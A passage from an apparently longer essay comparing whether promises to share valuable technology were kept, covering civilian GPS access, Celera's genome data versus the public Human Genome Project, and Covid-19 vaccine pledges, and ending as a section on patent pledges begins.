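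In April 1981, the Defense Department announced in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, that civilians worldwide would get the most accurate GPS signal possible "within the limits of national security considerations". *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System* (McLaughlin, 1997) reprints the notice. The department expected this to mean an accuracy of about 200 metres. It kept control of the signal's accuracy and would review the figure every year.

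The military probably planned a civilian GPS signal partly because of Transit, the Navy's earlier satellite system. The Navy had coded Transit's signals to keep outsiders from using them, but civilian pressure led to the release of the codes in 1967. By 1983, Transit had nearly 39,000 users, of whom only 800 were military. GPS had two codes from the start, so the military could let civilians use the system without giving them full access.

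The 1983 statement still mattered, even though Weeden (2025) found no presidential directive behind it and former officials could not recall any specific part of GPS policy that it changed. Several of them told him that people kept citing it in later arguments between civilian agencies and the military. The statement probably made it more embarrassing for any later administration to take the signal away.

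### The deliberate error and its removal

The military limited civilian accuracy to about 100 metres by adding a random error to the public signal, a practice it called selective availability. Engineers were considering the problem by June 1981, when Beser and Parkinson analysed it in *The Application of NAVSTAR Differential GPS to Civil Helicopter Operations*, a report for NASA.

Civilians got around the error with differential GPS, in which a receiver at a known location measures how far off the signal is and broadcasts a correction to receivers nearby. Some companies claimed accuracies of around 45 centimetres. The Transportation Department began building its own system to correct the signal for aircraft, so one part of the government was paying to correct an error that another part was adding. The military itself switched off the error during the 1991 Gulf War, when it was short of receivers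 and had bought more than 10,000 commercial ones.

Foreign governments worried that if their airlines came to depend on GPS, the United States might later withdraw it or charge for it. In a speech published by the Department of Transportation, an American official offered the 100-metre service to civil aviation worldwide, acknowledged the fear that "we might suddenly withdraw or start charging high fees", and said there was no such plan. In October 1994, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration put the offer in a letter to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel. The signal would be free of direct charges for the foreseeable future, subject to funding, and the United States would give at least six years' notice before ending it. Aviation Week's *Clinton says U.S. is committed to civil use of GPS* reported that President Bill Clinton also wrote to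 the agency to confirm the commitment.

These letters were diplomatic assurances that an airline could not have enforced in court. The White House made a firmer commitment in a March 1996 directive, guaranteeing continuous worldwide service without direct user fees. It also said it intended to end the deliberate error, which FlightGlobal reported would happen in four to ten years. Congress backed free access too, although one law, the U.S. Code's *Promotion of United States Global Positioning System standards*, only "encourages" the President to provide it.

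The error ended at midnight on 1 May 2000, about six years before the deadline. Clinton (2000) said in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* that civilians would be able to find their position up to ten times more accurately. Jackson (2000) was more cautious in *President orders elimination of 'fudge factor' in satellite positioning system*, reporting that receivers accurate to within 100 yards would become accurate to within 20.

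Clinton or any later president could have turned the error back on. In September 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the equipment to add the error. According to an official page, *Selective Availability*, this would make the 2000 decision permanent and remove a source of uncertainty for civilian users.

### Why these promises were easier to keep

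Those who promised to share lost little by doing so. The Physical Review gained nothing by holding on to old papers, and a satellite signal costs the same to broadcast however many people receive it. Civilian sales even saved the military money. In a 1975 study for the Defense Department, the expected cost of a receiver was about $25,000, but in 1993 the military bought almost 14,000 for less than $1,600 each. McLaughlin, an American officer, credits much of the saving to the size of the civilian market, though cheaper electronics clearly helped too.

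One drawback of public access was that an enemy could use the GPS signal to guide cruise missiles. Some defence officials also resented civilians as "free riders", and the idea of charging them came up several times from 1984 onwards. It never got far, largely because fees would have discouraged use and given other governments a reason to build their own systems.

American officials also had a less generous motive. Weeden writes that a free, accurate signal might have kept the whole world dependent on a system that the US military controlled. European governments saw the danger and started their own system, Galileo, in 1999. In *The Global Positioning System* (1995), Pace, Frost and colleagues had already warned that the United States would lose economic and diplomatic benefits if it proved to be an unreliable provider. Once users could switch to Galileo, the United States would lose more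 and gain less by breaking its promise.

The beneficiaries were also well placed to complain. Only a few scientists had fission papers withheld, and Tate could consult them directly. GPS users had manufacturers, an international aviation agency and the Transportation Department on their side, and the 1996 policy made that department joint chair of the board overseeing GPS. Attlee had to make his case in secret cables, whereas the Transportation Department could argue openly and build equipment that made the military's restriction less effective.

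Delay also made these promises easier to keep, because those who made them could wait until secrecy mattered less. By 1946 the Smyth Report had already revealed most of what the fission papers contained. The 1996 policy gave the military up to ten years to find another way to deny GPS to enemies, and Clinton ended the deliberate error in the civilian signal only after the military had shown that it could block the signals in a single region. Both cases are therefore weak evidence that people will give up something they still value. But the journal recorded the date each fission paper arrived, which protected the physicists' claim to the discovery even if publication took years.

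Both releases are also hard to reverse. Nobody can unpublish a journal issue, and GPS III satellites cannot add the deliberate error that earlier satellites put in the civilian signal. The United States can still jam civilian signals in a war zone, and it never promised to share the encrypted military ones.

The US government has been much slower to deliver GPS improvements that cost money. In 1999, Vice President Al Gore announced two new civilian signals. Weeden reported in September 2025 that one of them, designed for uses where lives depend on accuracy, was still not fully operational. The delays came from the new satellites and the ground system needed to run them.

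## The human genome: Celera and the public project

The Physical Review and the US military gave up little by sharing, but a company that had the human genome before anyone else could sell it. In the late 1990s, two rival projects were working out the genome's sequence, the order of the roughly 3 billion chemical letters in human DNA. Both had promised to give the results away. The Human Genome Project, paid for mainly by governments and a British charity, put its data online for free as it went along. Celera Genomics, an American company, sold subscriptions to its data and in 2001 published a draft genome under restrictive terms.

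The two projects produced much the same thing at the same time, so comparing them is almost a controlled experiment, but they differed in several ways, so the comparison cannot isolate a single cause. Both worked in public, and the only important secret was Celera's data.

### The Bermuda Principles

David Haussler recalls in the UCSC Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* that before the Human Genome Project, successful biomedical researchers kept their data to themselves for as long as they could. In the early 1990s, the project's American funders asked researchers to release their data within six months.

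In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who were sequencing the genome of a nematode worm, proposed releasing the data every day. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to worm research, where early sharing had helped laboratories check quality and avoid duplicating work.

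Under the resulting Bermuda Principles, sequencing centres would post any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters as soon as possible, preferably daily, and send finished sequence to public databases immediately. The scientists at the meeting wanted to stop large centres from "establishing a privileged position in the exploitation and control" of the sequence, according to the summary in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*. A year later, the scientists raised the threshold to 2,000 letters.

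Official reports called the vote unanimous. Maynard Olson, a geneticist who had boycotted the meeting, doubted that even a majority supported the principles. He thought laboratories needed more than 24 hours just to find out whether a machine was running properly. Craig Venter, who then ran a nonprofit sequencing institute and later led Celera, also objected to releasing unchecked data.

The scientists in Bermuda had no power to bind anyone, but their funders did. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing, and in 1996 both made rapid release a condition of their grants. The NIH could not simply forbid patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act, a US law, lets grant recipients own what they invent with federal money. Instead, it told recipients that raw sequence was unsuitable for patenting and that it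 would watch for attempts to patent it.

Foreign governments were harder to control. Germany's research ministry let scientists keep data confidential for up to six months, then gave German companies three months of privileged access. In a March 1997 letter, Francis Collins, who ran the NIH's genome institute, and Aristides Patrinos of the Department of Energy warned the ministry that a country with such restrictions was not really taking part in the project. By early 1998, the ministry had exempted its human sequencing centres. Japan received a similar letter that year. The pressure worked largely because scientists in both countries badly wanted to stay in the project.

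The centres complied less strictly than the project's leaders later implied. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that technical problems limited some centres to quarterly releases in 1997, and that few managed daily release. The promise still counts as kept, since the sequence came out long before the papers about it and was complete by 2003. Genome Biology (2003) reported that other researchers could use the data freely but could not publish an analysis of the whole genome before the project's scientists did. This protected the sequencers' credit, much as dates of receipt had done for the fission papers.

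### What Celera promised in 1998

In May 1998, Venter and Perkin-Elmer, a maker of sequencing machines, announced that they would form a company to sequence the genome within three years, for $200–250 million. The public project was mapping the genome first and then sequencing pieces from known positions. Venter planned to skip the map, break the whole genome into random fragments, and use computers to fit them together where they overlapped.

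Venter and several colleagues wrote in the journal Science that their business plan relied on "complete public availability of the sequence data". On 17 June, Venter told Congress that the company planned to release data "into the public domain at least every 3 months" and the complete sequence at the end (House Committee on Science, *The Human Genome Project*, hearing record, 1998). In written answers, he added that the data would be free and that the company would place no restrictions on them. It would make money from software, database services and patents on 100 to 300 medically important genes.

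Venter could point to some evidence of good faith. A year earlier, his institute had given up $38 million by ending a partnership with a company. He said the main reason was a disagreement with the company about releasing data.

Two other witnesses doubted that the promise would last. Collins accepted that Venter was sincere but warned that business demands, personnel or the stockholders' wishes might change. Olson wrote that the promises were not "binding commitments" and that Perkin-Elmer was free, "as it should be", to change its position. Both were describing the commitment problem before the company had sequenced anything. Venter was under oath to describe the plan honestly, but the oath did not oblige Celera to carry it out.

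| | Public project | Celera |
|---|---|---|
| What | Human sequence from all large centres | Raw sequence, then the complete genome |
| To whom | Everyone | Everyone |
| Form | Scientists' agreement, then grant conditions | Journal article and testimony |
| Trigger | Assembly of 1,000 letters, later 2,000 | Every three months, and completion |
| Who could enforce it | Funders | Nobody outside the company |

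### From free release to subscriptions

Celera started on the human genome in September 1999 and never made a quarterly release. Maxson Jones and colleagues point out that it is unclear what one would have contained, because Celera's method did not produce sequence in sections that it could release one at a time. But Venter had described the method and promised quarterly data in the same testimony.

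When Venter returned to the subcommittee in April 2000, he said in *Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter, Ph.D* (2000) that Celera's founding principles included releasing the genome free on its own website "when it is completed". He no longer mentioned quarterly releases or the public domain. Five large drug companies were already subscribing to the database, and Celera wanted legal protection to stop competitors from reselling it.

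Merging the two efforts might have avoided the dispute. Venter said he had offered to collaborate with the NIH before launching Celera, and that the NIH and the Wellcome Trust had blocked a later arrangement with the Department of Energy. Further talks failed in early 2000. Leaders of the public project objected that Celera wanted exclusive commercial rights to the combined data for up to five years. Even without a merger, Celera was free to use the public data. In January 2000, it estimated that its own sequence covered 81 percent of the genome, and that adding the public data raised the coverage to 90 percent.

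Patrinos negotiated a truce, and in June 2000 Collins and Venter stood beside President Clinton as he announced the first survey of the genome. The two teams published separately in February 2001. The journal Science normally required authors to put sequences in a public database, but it let Celera keep its data on its own website. Many geneticists protested, and the public project sent its paper to Nature.

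Academics could use Celera's data for free in non-commercial research and publish their results. Most users needed a subscription to get more than a million letters of DNA through the database, according to Maxson Jones and colleagues, although Celera gave a free DVD to people who agreed not to redistribute or commercialise the data. Companies had to negotiate a licence for commercial use. The economist Heidi Williams, in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), cites a report that drug companies paid $5–15 million a year for access and universities and nonprofits paid $7,500–15,000 per laboratory.

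Venter left Celera in January 2002 as the company turned towards developing drugs. In 2005 Celera closed its subscription business and agreed to put its sequence data in GenBank, the American public database. By then the public project had finished, so the data were worth far less.

Celera argued in its defence that private investors had paid for the data and that anyone could subscribe. Venter compared the data to a newspaper, which readers pay for without accusing the publisher of secrecy. Other genomics companies kept their human sequence private altogether, and many demanded royalties on discoveries that customers made with it. Celera did not demand such royalties. Its challenge also led the public project to move its finishing date from 2005 to 2003.

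These are good arguments for Celera's business, which probably got useful data to some researchers sooner. They are weaker as a defence of its conduct, because Venter knew in 1998 that investors would pay for the work and still promised the raw sequence without charge or restrictions. On the verdict scale, Celera broke its promise of quarterly release and narrowed its promise of a free genome. It put the fruit fly genome in GenBank in 2000, as promised, but drug companies had much less reason to pay for the fly data.

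### What Celera's restrictions cost

Williams measured how the restrictions affected later research. By 2003, the public project had sequenced every gene in Celera's 2001 draft, so Celera's control of any gene lasted two years at most. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 were available only from Celera for some of that time. For each gene, Williams counted papers linking it to a disease or other trait and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test that used it.

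Celera's genes averaged 1.2 papers each between 2001 and 2009, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered tests for 3.0 percent of Celera's genes and 5.4 percent of the others. But the public project had sequenced genes of known medical importance early, so Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with. Adjusting for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001 narrowed the gap but did not close it.

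Williams then followed the same genes over time, using the equation

Y(g,t) = α + δ(g) + γ(t) + β × C(g,t) + ε(g,t).

Y is the amount of research on gene g in year t. C is 1 while only Celera has the gene and 0 once it is public. δ accounts for permanent differences between genes, such as their medical importance, and γ accounts for changes that affect all genes in a given year. β is the effect of Celera's control after accounting for these differences and changes. α is a constant and ε is the error. Williams estimated that Celera's control reduced research by 0.11 papers per gene per year, about 45 percent of the average. It also lowered the chance that a gene had a known link to a trait by 8.3 percentage points.

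A third test compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. The number of new papers per year soon evened out, but scientists still knew less about the genes Celera had held longer. The results were consistent with an extra year of restriction causing the permanent loss of a year's research.

Williams estimated the overall loss in later research and products at 20 to 30 percent. She also calculated that there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more diagnostic tests if Celera's genes had done as well as the others. Those totals are probably too high because the simple comparison behind them does not adjust for Celera's genes being less promising.

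The drop in papers is a problem for Celera's defence, since academics were allowed to use the data for research. Williams suspects that the difficulty of negotiating licences put people off, but the study cannot show which of Celera's terms caused the drop.

Williams also notes the study does not show that Celera did more harm than good. If competition from Celera brought forward the sequencing of the whole genome, the benefit could easily outweigh the loss on 6 percent of genes. Some researchers may also have switched from Celera's genes to public ones, in which case total research fell by less than the comparison suggests. Celera's restrictions came from contracts, so the result may not apply to patents. In 2019, Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research.

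### Why the public project kept its promise

Celera earned much of its money by holding data back, which the public centres' funding terms did not allow them to do. Venter said drug companies had subscribed "knowing damn well" that the data would be public in two years, because they did not want to wait. Celera was mainly selling early access, and free quarterly releases would have removed most of its subscribers' head start.

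Private funding alone does not explain the difference. From 1994, the drug company Merck paid Waterston's laboratory to sequence fragments of human genes and put them in GenBank within 48 hours. Merck worried that other companies' broad patents on genes would get in the way of its drug business, so it gained from making the data public, whereas Celera was selling the data it had promised to give away.

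Competition strengthened the public project's promise. Daily release had been a contested laboratory practice until Celera appeared, and Collins then used daily release to persuade Congress that the public project was still worth funding. If the centres had then withheld data, they would have undermined the case for their own budget. Waterston doubts that the Bermuda agreement would have had the same impact without Celera. Competition weakened Celera's promise, because anything the company released early would have helped a rival that was giving the same product away.

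Frequent release also kept public centres from building up a large stock of valuable data. Elbert Branscomb, who ran the Department of Energy's sequencing institute, said that centres had to "sequence blind" and post each day's output even if it contained an exciting gene. Other scientists could soon see when a centre fell behind. Celera dropped its quarterly schedule, so it had to make one large decision about sharing at the end, when it had the most to lose.

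The public centres could not take back sequence they had already posted, so a funder or government that changed its mind could withhold only new sequence. Celera could change its terms for as long as the data stayed on its own servers. The publicly posted data also made it harder for anyone to patent the same genes later.

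## Covid-19 vaccine pledges

In the spring and summer of 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine had succeeded in a large trial, a British university, a drug company, the Chinese government and an international purchasing scheme called COVAX all promised to share the vaccines they hoped to have. Vaccines are harder to share than Celera's genome data, which the company could have posted at almost no cost. Every dose had to be manufactured, and in early 2021 the world had far too few.

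These cases only partly resemble secret projects. The developers announced their plans and published trial results, but kept most contracts, prices and manufacturing know-how secret. *How the ‘Oxford’ Covid-19 vaccine became the ‘AstraZeneca’ Covid-19 vaccine* (Garrison, 2020) reports that the Netherlands classified its vaccine negotiations as state secrets after the European Commission insisted on confidential purchase agreements.

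| Promisor | What it promised | To whom | Trigger or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford University | Open licences | Organisations able to supply the vaccine | The pandemic, as the WHO defined it |
| AstraZeneca | Doses without profit | All buyers | Until the pandemic ended |
| China | A "global public good" | Developing countries above all | When a Chinese vaccine became available |
| COVAX | Two billion doses | Participating countries, rich and poor | End of 2021 |

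A government with a signed supply contract could try to enforce it. The wider promises in the table had no such backing.

### Oxford's open licences

Oxford scientists began designing their vaccine on 10 January 2020, the day Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence. They used a modified chimpanzee cold virus to carry the gene for the coronavirus's spike protein into human cells. Public bodies had paid for 97 to 99 percent of the work on this carrier technology over two decades, according to *Towards a new model of global health justice*.

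That spring, Oxford University Innovation, the university's licensing company, set out its policy in *Expedited access for COVID-19 related IP*. Its "default approach" would be to offer non-exclusive, royalty-free licences to organisations that supplied products free, at cost or at a small margin. The licences would last only for the pandemic, "as defined by the WHO" (World Health Organization). MediWales (2020) described the offer in a news item headed 23 April. Stoten (2020), the company's chief operating officer, later explained that it had wanted to set clear expectations and speed up access.

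The Oxford researchers seem to have meant their pledge. By late April they had recruited manufacturing partners in Britain, the Netherlands, the United States and India, including the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker. None of these partners had exclusive marketing rights. Adrian Hill, who directed Oxford's vaccine institute, told the New York Times that he did not believe in exclusive licences during a pandemic.

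Three days after that article, on 30 April, Oxford announced a partnership with AstraZeneca, a large British-Swedish drug company with little experience of vaccines. A UK government document dates the resulting licence to 17 May and describes it as exclusive and worldwide, covering know-how as well as patents. KFF Health News' *They Pledged to Donate Rights to Their COVID Vaccine* reported that the deal did not guarantee low prices. The charity MSF later complained that the licence had still not been published, although the British government had put £84 million into the vaccine.

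Several people had pushed Oxford to work with a big company. Garrison cites reports that Bill Gates urged the scientists to do so, and that he had leverage as a founder of the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which was funding vaccine work. Oxford may also not have been free to give the technology away. Vaccitech, founded in 2016 by Hill and the vaccine's lead scientist, Sarah Gilbert, said it owned the carrier technology jointly with the university. Hill and Gilbert each held about 5 percent of its shares, and a venture capital firm held about 44 percent.

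Oxford reversed its promise almost seven months before the vaccine's first efficacy results, so success cannot have caused the reversal. The promise seems to have kept some resources away rather than attracting them, since the New York Times attributed the lack of a major North American manufacturer to the university's reluctance to grant an exclusive licence.

Oxford narrowed its promise. Its policy allowed "a different approach" where nothing else would achieve global deployment at scale, and Oxford could argue that this was such a case. But a manufacturer that might have had a licence from the university now had to accept whatever AstraZeneca offered. The policy page is undated. Garrison was citing the exception by October 2020, but if Oxford added it after April, it would be fairer to say that Oxford broke its promise.

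### AstraZeneca's pledge to make no profit

In the April announcement, the partners said that for the duration of the pandemic they would recover only the costs of production and distribution. They did not say who would decide when the pandemic was over. Garrison assumed the WHO would have to formally announce its end.

The Financial Times saw a copy of AstraZeneca's agreement with Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health institute, in October 2020. The Hill's *AstraZeneca’s no-profit pledge for vaccine has expiration date* reports that the agreement defined the "Pandemic Period" as ending on 1 July 2021 unless AstraZeneca, "acting in good faith", considered that the pandemic was continuing. This let AstraZeneca make a decision that Oxford's policy had left to the WHO. Fiocruz's *Covid-19 Vaccine* confirms the July date and presents the terms as a good deal for Brazil, which would by then be able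 to make the vaccine itself. Moderna's pledge not to enforce its vaccine patents during the pandemic also depended on when the pandemic was considered over.

AstraZeneca kept its no-profit pricing past July. On 12 November 2021, it announced in *Year to date and Q3 2021 results* (2021) that it would "progressively transition the vaccine to modest profitability" as new orders came in. Infections in Europe were rising again at the time (Euronews, 2021), and the WHO did not end its emergency declaration until May 2023, 18 months later.

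AstraZeneca's accounts support the claim that it had not been profiting from the vaccine until then. In the first nine months of 2021, the vaccine brought in $2.2 billion and reduced earnings by three cents a share, which works out to a loss of roughly $40 million. But the company decided which costs to charge to the vaccine, and outsiders could not check them, although it reportedly offered to show its books to the US government.

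Prices are harder to reconcile with a single idea of "cost". The Associated Press' *AstraZeneca to book modest profit from coronavirus vaccine* put the at-cost price at around $2 to $3 a dose. Some buyers paid considerably more, and the figures emerged in odd ways:

| Buyer | Reported price per dose | How it became known |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €1.78 (about $2.15); later reports gave $3.50 | A Belgian minister's tweet, then press reports |
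| COVAX | At most $3 | An announcement by its funders |
| Brazil | $3.16, including technology transfer | Fiocruz's announcement |
| South Africa | $5.25 | A health official's statement |

*Structural violence and the biomedical innovation system* contrasts the South African price with the $3.50 that the EU was allegedly paying. South Africa's doses came from a different supplier, the Serum Institute, which may explain part of the gap. The South African official said he had been told that richer countries paid less because they had invested in research and development. But about 2,000 South Africans had also contributed to that research by volunteering for the vaccine's trials.

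AstraZeneca and its partners had released more than 1.5 billion doses by the end of September 2021, for supply in over 170 countries. Pfizer, which had made no such pledge, took in almost $37 billion from its vaccine that year, so AstraZeneca probably gave up far more than the Physical Review or the US military had. AstraZeneca did gain goodwill, and Garrison quotes a bank analyst who called its approach "a textbook example of optimal public relations and government affairs strategy".

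AstraZeneca narrowed its pledge when it ended the no-profit period on its own judgement. It may also have narrowed which countries the pledge covered. In November 2020, Oxford had said the vaccine would stay not-for-profit "in perpetuity" for low- and middle-income countries. A year later, AstraZeneca mentioned only low-income countries, according to Euronews.

The question of Oxford's royalties is unresolved. In the same nine months of 2021, AstraZeneca recorded $80 million due from the Serum Institute and, as a result, an equal charge for what it owed under its Oxford licence. Oxford had promised to put any royalties into medical research, but its original policy was to charge none until the pandemic was over.

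### China's "global public good"

On 18 May 2020, President Xi Jinping told the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, that a Chinese vaccine would become "a global public good" once it was available. He described this as China's contribution to making vaccines accessible and affordable in developing countries.

Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using. A vaccine formula could be a public good if its owner published it, but a dose cannot, because each dose used leaves one fewer for everyone else. Xi did not say that China would publish anything or give doses away, and he named no quantity or price, so his statement barely counts as a promise by the test that Thomson and colleagues use for election pledges.

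China supplied a great deal of vaccine. In September 2021, Xi told the United Nations that China would try to provide two billion doses by the end of the year, and the Chinese government later said it had done so, to more than 120 countries and international organisations. In the same speech, Xi promised to donate 100 million doses to developing countries, 5 percent of the total. Bridge Consulting, a Beijing firm that tracked the deals, found that China sold the great majority of the doses it sent abroad that year.

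Many of those doses were expensive. Hungary published a contract showing that it paid €30 a dose for the vaccine made by the state company Sinopharm. A Bangladeshi official revealed a price of $10 a dose, and the Chinese side complained because it was supposed to be confidential. Both prices were well above what AstraZeneca's buyers were paying.

China's doses came early, which counts in its favour. Indonesia, Turkey and Chile relied heavily on Chinese vaccines in the first half of 2021, when they could get little else. Chinese companies also let factories in several countries bottle the vaccine. China had very few infections at home, which made exporting easier for it than for India.

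China largely kept its promise to make its vaccines accessible, but it narrowed its promise to make them affordable. The wording of its pledge never committed it to free doses or an open formula, and anyone who took "public good" to mean either got much less than they expected.

### COVAX and the missing doses

In 2020, CEPI, the WHO and Gavi (an alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries) set up COVAX to buy Covid-19 vaccines for the whole world and share them fairly. COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, but it had no vaccine of its own and first had to get the doses from others.

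By 30 September 2021, AstraZeneca and the Serum Institute had delivered more than 145 million doses through COVAX, which AstraZeneca described as approximately half of COVAX's total supply. That implies a total of about 290 million doses, or 15 percent of the year's target. Deliveries then sped up, reaching a little over 900 million by the end of December, according to Gavi. COVAX had delivered nearly two billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023.

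The verdict is "kept late", which is generous because supply was already overtaking demand by the end of 2021, so many of the later doses arrived when they were much less useful. According to UNICEF, the UN children's fund, poorer countries turned away more than 100 million donated doses in December 2021 alone, mostly because the doses were close to expiring.

Rich countries signed contracts for vaccines early, while COVAX was still raising money. In *Reserving coronavirus disease 2019 vaccines for global access* (BMJ, 2020), Anthony So and Joshua Woo counted 7.48 billion doses that governments had reserved by mid-November 2020. High-income countries, with 14 percent of the world's people, had reserved 51 percent of those doses.

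The AstraZeneca orders were divided more equally between richer and poorer countries. By autumn 2020, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain had ordered a total of 820 million doses. The Serum Institute had agreed to supply a billion to low- and middle-income countries, including India, and 300 million more to COVAX. But those 1.3 billion doses all depended on one company in India. Its chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, warned in 2020 that India might restrict vaccine exports, as it had already done with some medicines. Garrison noted the warning that October and urged AstraZeneca to find more factories for poorer countries.

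In September 2020, Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the United Nations that India's vaccine production would help "all humanity". In March 2021, as infections in India rose steeply, the government in effect stopped vaccine exports. UNICEF said in mid-May that COVAX was about to deliver its 65 millionth dose when it should have reached at least 170 million, and that the shortfall would approach 190 million in June. The Serum Institute resumed shipments to COVAX only in late November. It is hard to blame a government for keeping vaccines at home during one of the worst outbreaks of the pandemic, but COVAX needed the promise to hold in such a crisis.

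COVAX's contract with the Serum Institute gave it little protection, because the Indian government blocked the company's vaccine exports. The European Union was better able to enforce its contract. When AstraZeneca fell far behind on its European deliveries in early 2021, the European Commission sued the company in a Brussels court. In June the court ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million doses by late September or pay a penalty.

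### Did exclusive partners and early orders produce vaccines faster?

The best defence of Oxford's decision to take an exclusive partner is that manufacturers made far more of its vaccine than of one that had no such partner. Researchers at Texas Children's Hospital and Baylor College of Medicine did not patent their Covid-19 vaccine and offered it to manufacturers in poorer countries for modest fees. Journalists praised them, and their leaders were nominated for the Nobel Peace Prize. *Contrasting academic approaches to COVID-19 vaccine production and distribution* (Contreras and Shadlen, 2024) reports that manufacturers had made about 100 million doses of the Texas vaccine by June 2023, compared with about 3.1 billion of Oxford's.

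Contreras and Shadlen attribute much of the difference to know-how. The Texas team gave hands-on help to two companies, one in India and one in Indonesia. AstraZeneca's engineers trained 25 manufacturers in 15 countries to make a newer and less familiar kind of vaccine. The Oxford scientists wrote that global production on this scale was beyond a university-led project.

Contreras and Shadlen acknowledge the comparison's main weaknesses. India authorised the Texas vaccine on 28 December 2021, a year after Britain authorised Oxford's, so the Texas vaccine entered a market that was already full. The US government's vaccine programme had also refused the Texas team's request for money. With funding similar to Oxford's and a large partner, the Texas vaccine might have done much better.

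The comparison is also stronger evidence for having a big partner than for giving that partner exclusive rights. The Serum Institute made about 60 percent of the Oxford vaccine, or nearly 1.9 billion doses, and it had joined Oxford's non-exclusive network before AstraZeneca arrived. It may not have made so many without the later money and contracts, since the network was planning to make tens to hundreds of millions of doses in 2021. The other manufacturers made about 1.2 billion doses, which is still twelve times the Texas total. Oxford probably needed a company like AstraZeneca, but AstraZeneca might have accepted a non-exclusive licence, since governments were paying for much of the work and protecting the company against lawsuits.

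Advance purchases more plausibly sped up vaccine production. Companies usually wait for trial results before making a product in bulk. In 2020, governments paid them to start earlier, with money that would have been wasted if the vaccines had failed. The Oxford network used this money to expand production while its trials were still running. COVAX and its backers also made advance orders, so few critics object to the practice itself.

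The objection is that buyers got priority in return. Some used it badly. The United States ordered 300 million AstraZeneca doses but never authorised the vaccine, and it did not agree to share any of them until April 2021, when it offered up to 60 million. The harm to poorer countries was large. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) uses a mathematical model to estimate that vaccines would have prevented 45 percent more deaths in low-income countries if each country had met COVAX's goal of vaccinating a fifth of its people by the end of 2021. Countries fell short partly because of missed deliveries, but some also struggled to give out the doses they had.

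Early public money probably brought more vaccine sooner, but rich countries could have provided it without taking so much of the first supply. They could have paid the same companies on condition that a fixed share went to other countries from the first day. They had little reason to ask for this in 2020, when each government was trying to protect its own voters.

### Contracts signed before the next pandemic

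One such arrangement already existed, but only for influenza. It grew out of a dispute that began around the start of 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO laboratories. Foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. During the swine flu pandemic of 2009, rich countries again bought up most of the early vaccine.

In May 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. As WHO's *Influenza* (2024) explains, countries are expected to share flu viruses that might cause a pandemic with a network of laboratories. A company that receives material from the network signs a legally binding contract to supply the WHO in the next influenza pandemic. Contracts for vaccines and antivirals reserve a percentage of future production for the WHO, which receives its share as the company produces it, without waiting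 for other customers. Companies that use the network also currently pay a combined $28 million a year, mostly to help countries with weak health systems prepare.

By 2026 the WHO had more than 100 supply contracts and had collected $350 million. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that the contracts secure about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production. If manufacturers could make around 4 billion doses in a year, a moderate estimate, the WHO would get roughly 450 million. The PIP framework addresses the commitment problem directly by obtaining these commitments while exclusivity is worth little and companies want the virus samples. But companies have never had to deliver vaccines under the contracts, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. The contracts also bind companies but not governments, so an export ban like India's could still stop deliveries.

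The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend the idea to other diseases. Under Article 12 ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025), participating manufacturers would sign contracts giving the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of their vaccines, drugs and tests as they made them. They would donate at least 10 percent of their output, and the WHO could buy the rest of its share at affordable prices. A "pandemic emergency" under international health rules would trigger this duty, so companies could not decide for themselves when it began.

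Other articles in the World Health Assembly (2025) text use softer language to address problems that Covid-19 exposed. Governments must develop policies on access conditions for the research they fund, and these conditions may include licences "preferably on a non-exclusive basis". They "shall endeavour" to publish the terms of their vaccine purchases during a pandemic. They recognise that emergency trade restrictions should be targeted and temporary, but do not give up the right to impose them. Transfers of know-how would happen only "as mutually agreed".

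None of this is in force. The members left the details of Article 12 to an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, and in May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish it. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the main disputes. More than 80 countries, many of them African, have proposed standard contracts that would attach enforceable duties to pathogen access from the outset. The European Union and other industrialised countries reply that heavy obligations at the earliest stage of research could slow it, burden small companies and drive users to get their data elsewhere. The new mandate requires the negotiators to develop legally binding contracts, which makes it harder to fall back on voluntary pledges.

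Progress since then has been slow. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that the September session ended without consensus, even on which pathogens the annex should cover, although delegates thought their positions were converging. *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (WHO, 2026) reported that after another round in November, the members again said they would finish the annex in time for the May 2027 Assembly.

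Countries can sign the agreement only after the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement will take effect only after 60 ratifications, as CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* explains. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left the WHO in January 2026. If a new coronavirus spread before the agreement took effect, it would not give the WHO a claim to any manufacturer's output.

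## Patent pledges tested in court

Courts have rarely decided whether a promise to share technology is binding, but they have done so for patents. Several companies have publicly promised not to enforce certain patents, or to license them on fair terms, and then ended up in disputes with someone who invoked the promise. The rulings are probably the best evidence of what makes a promise to share enforceable. Patents are public, so these cases resemble secret projects only where they also involved know-how, as with Moderna's vaccine.

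### What a pledge is and why firms make one

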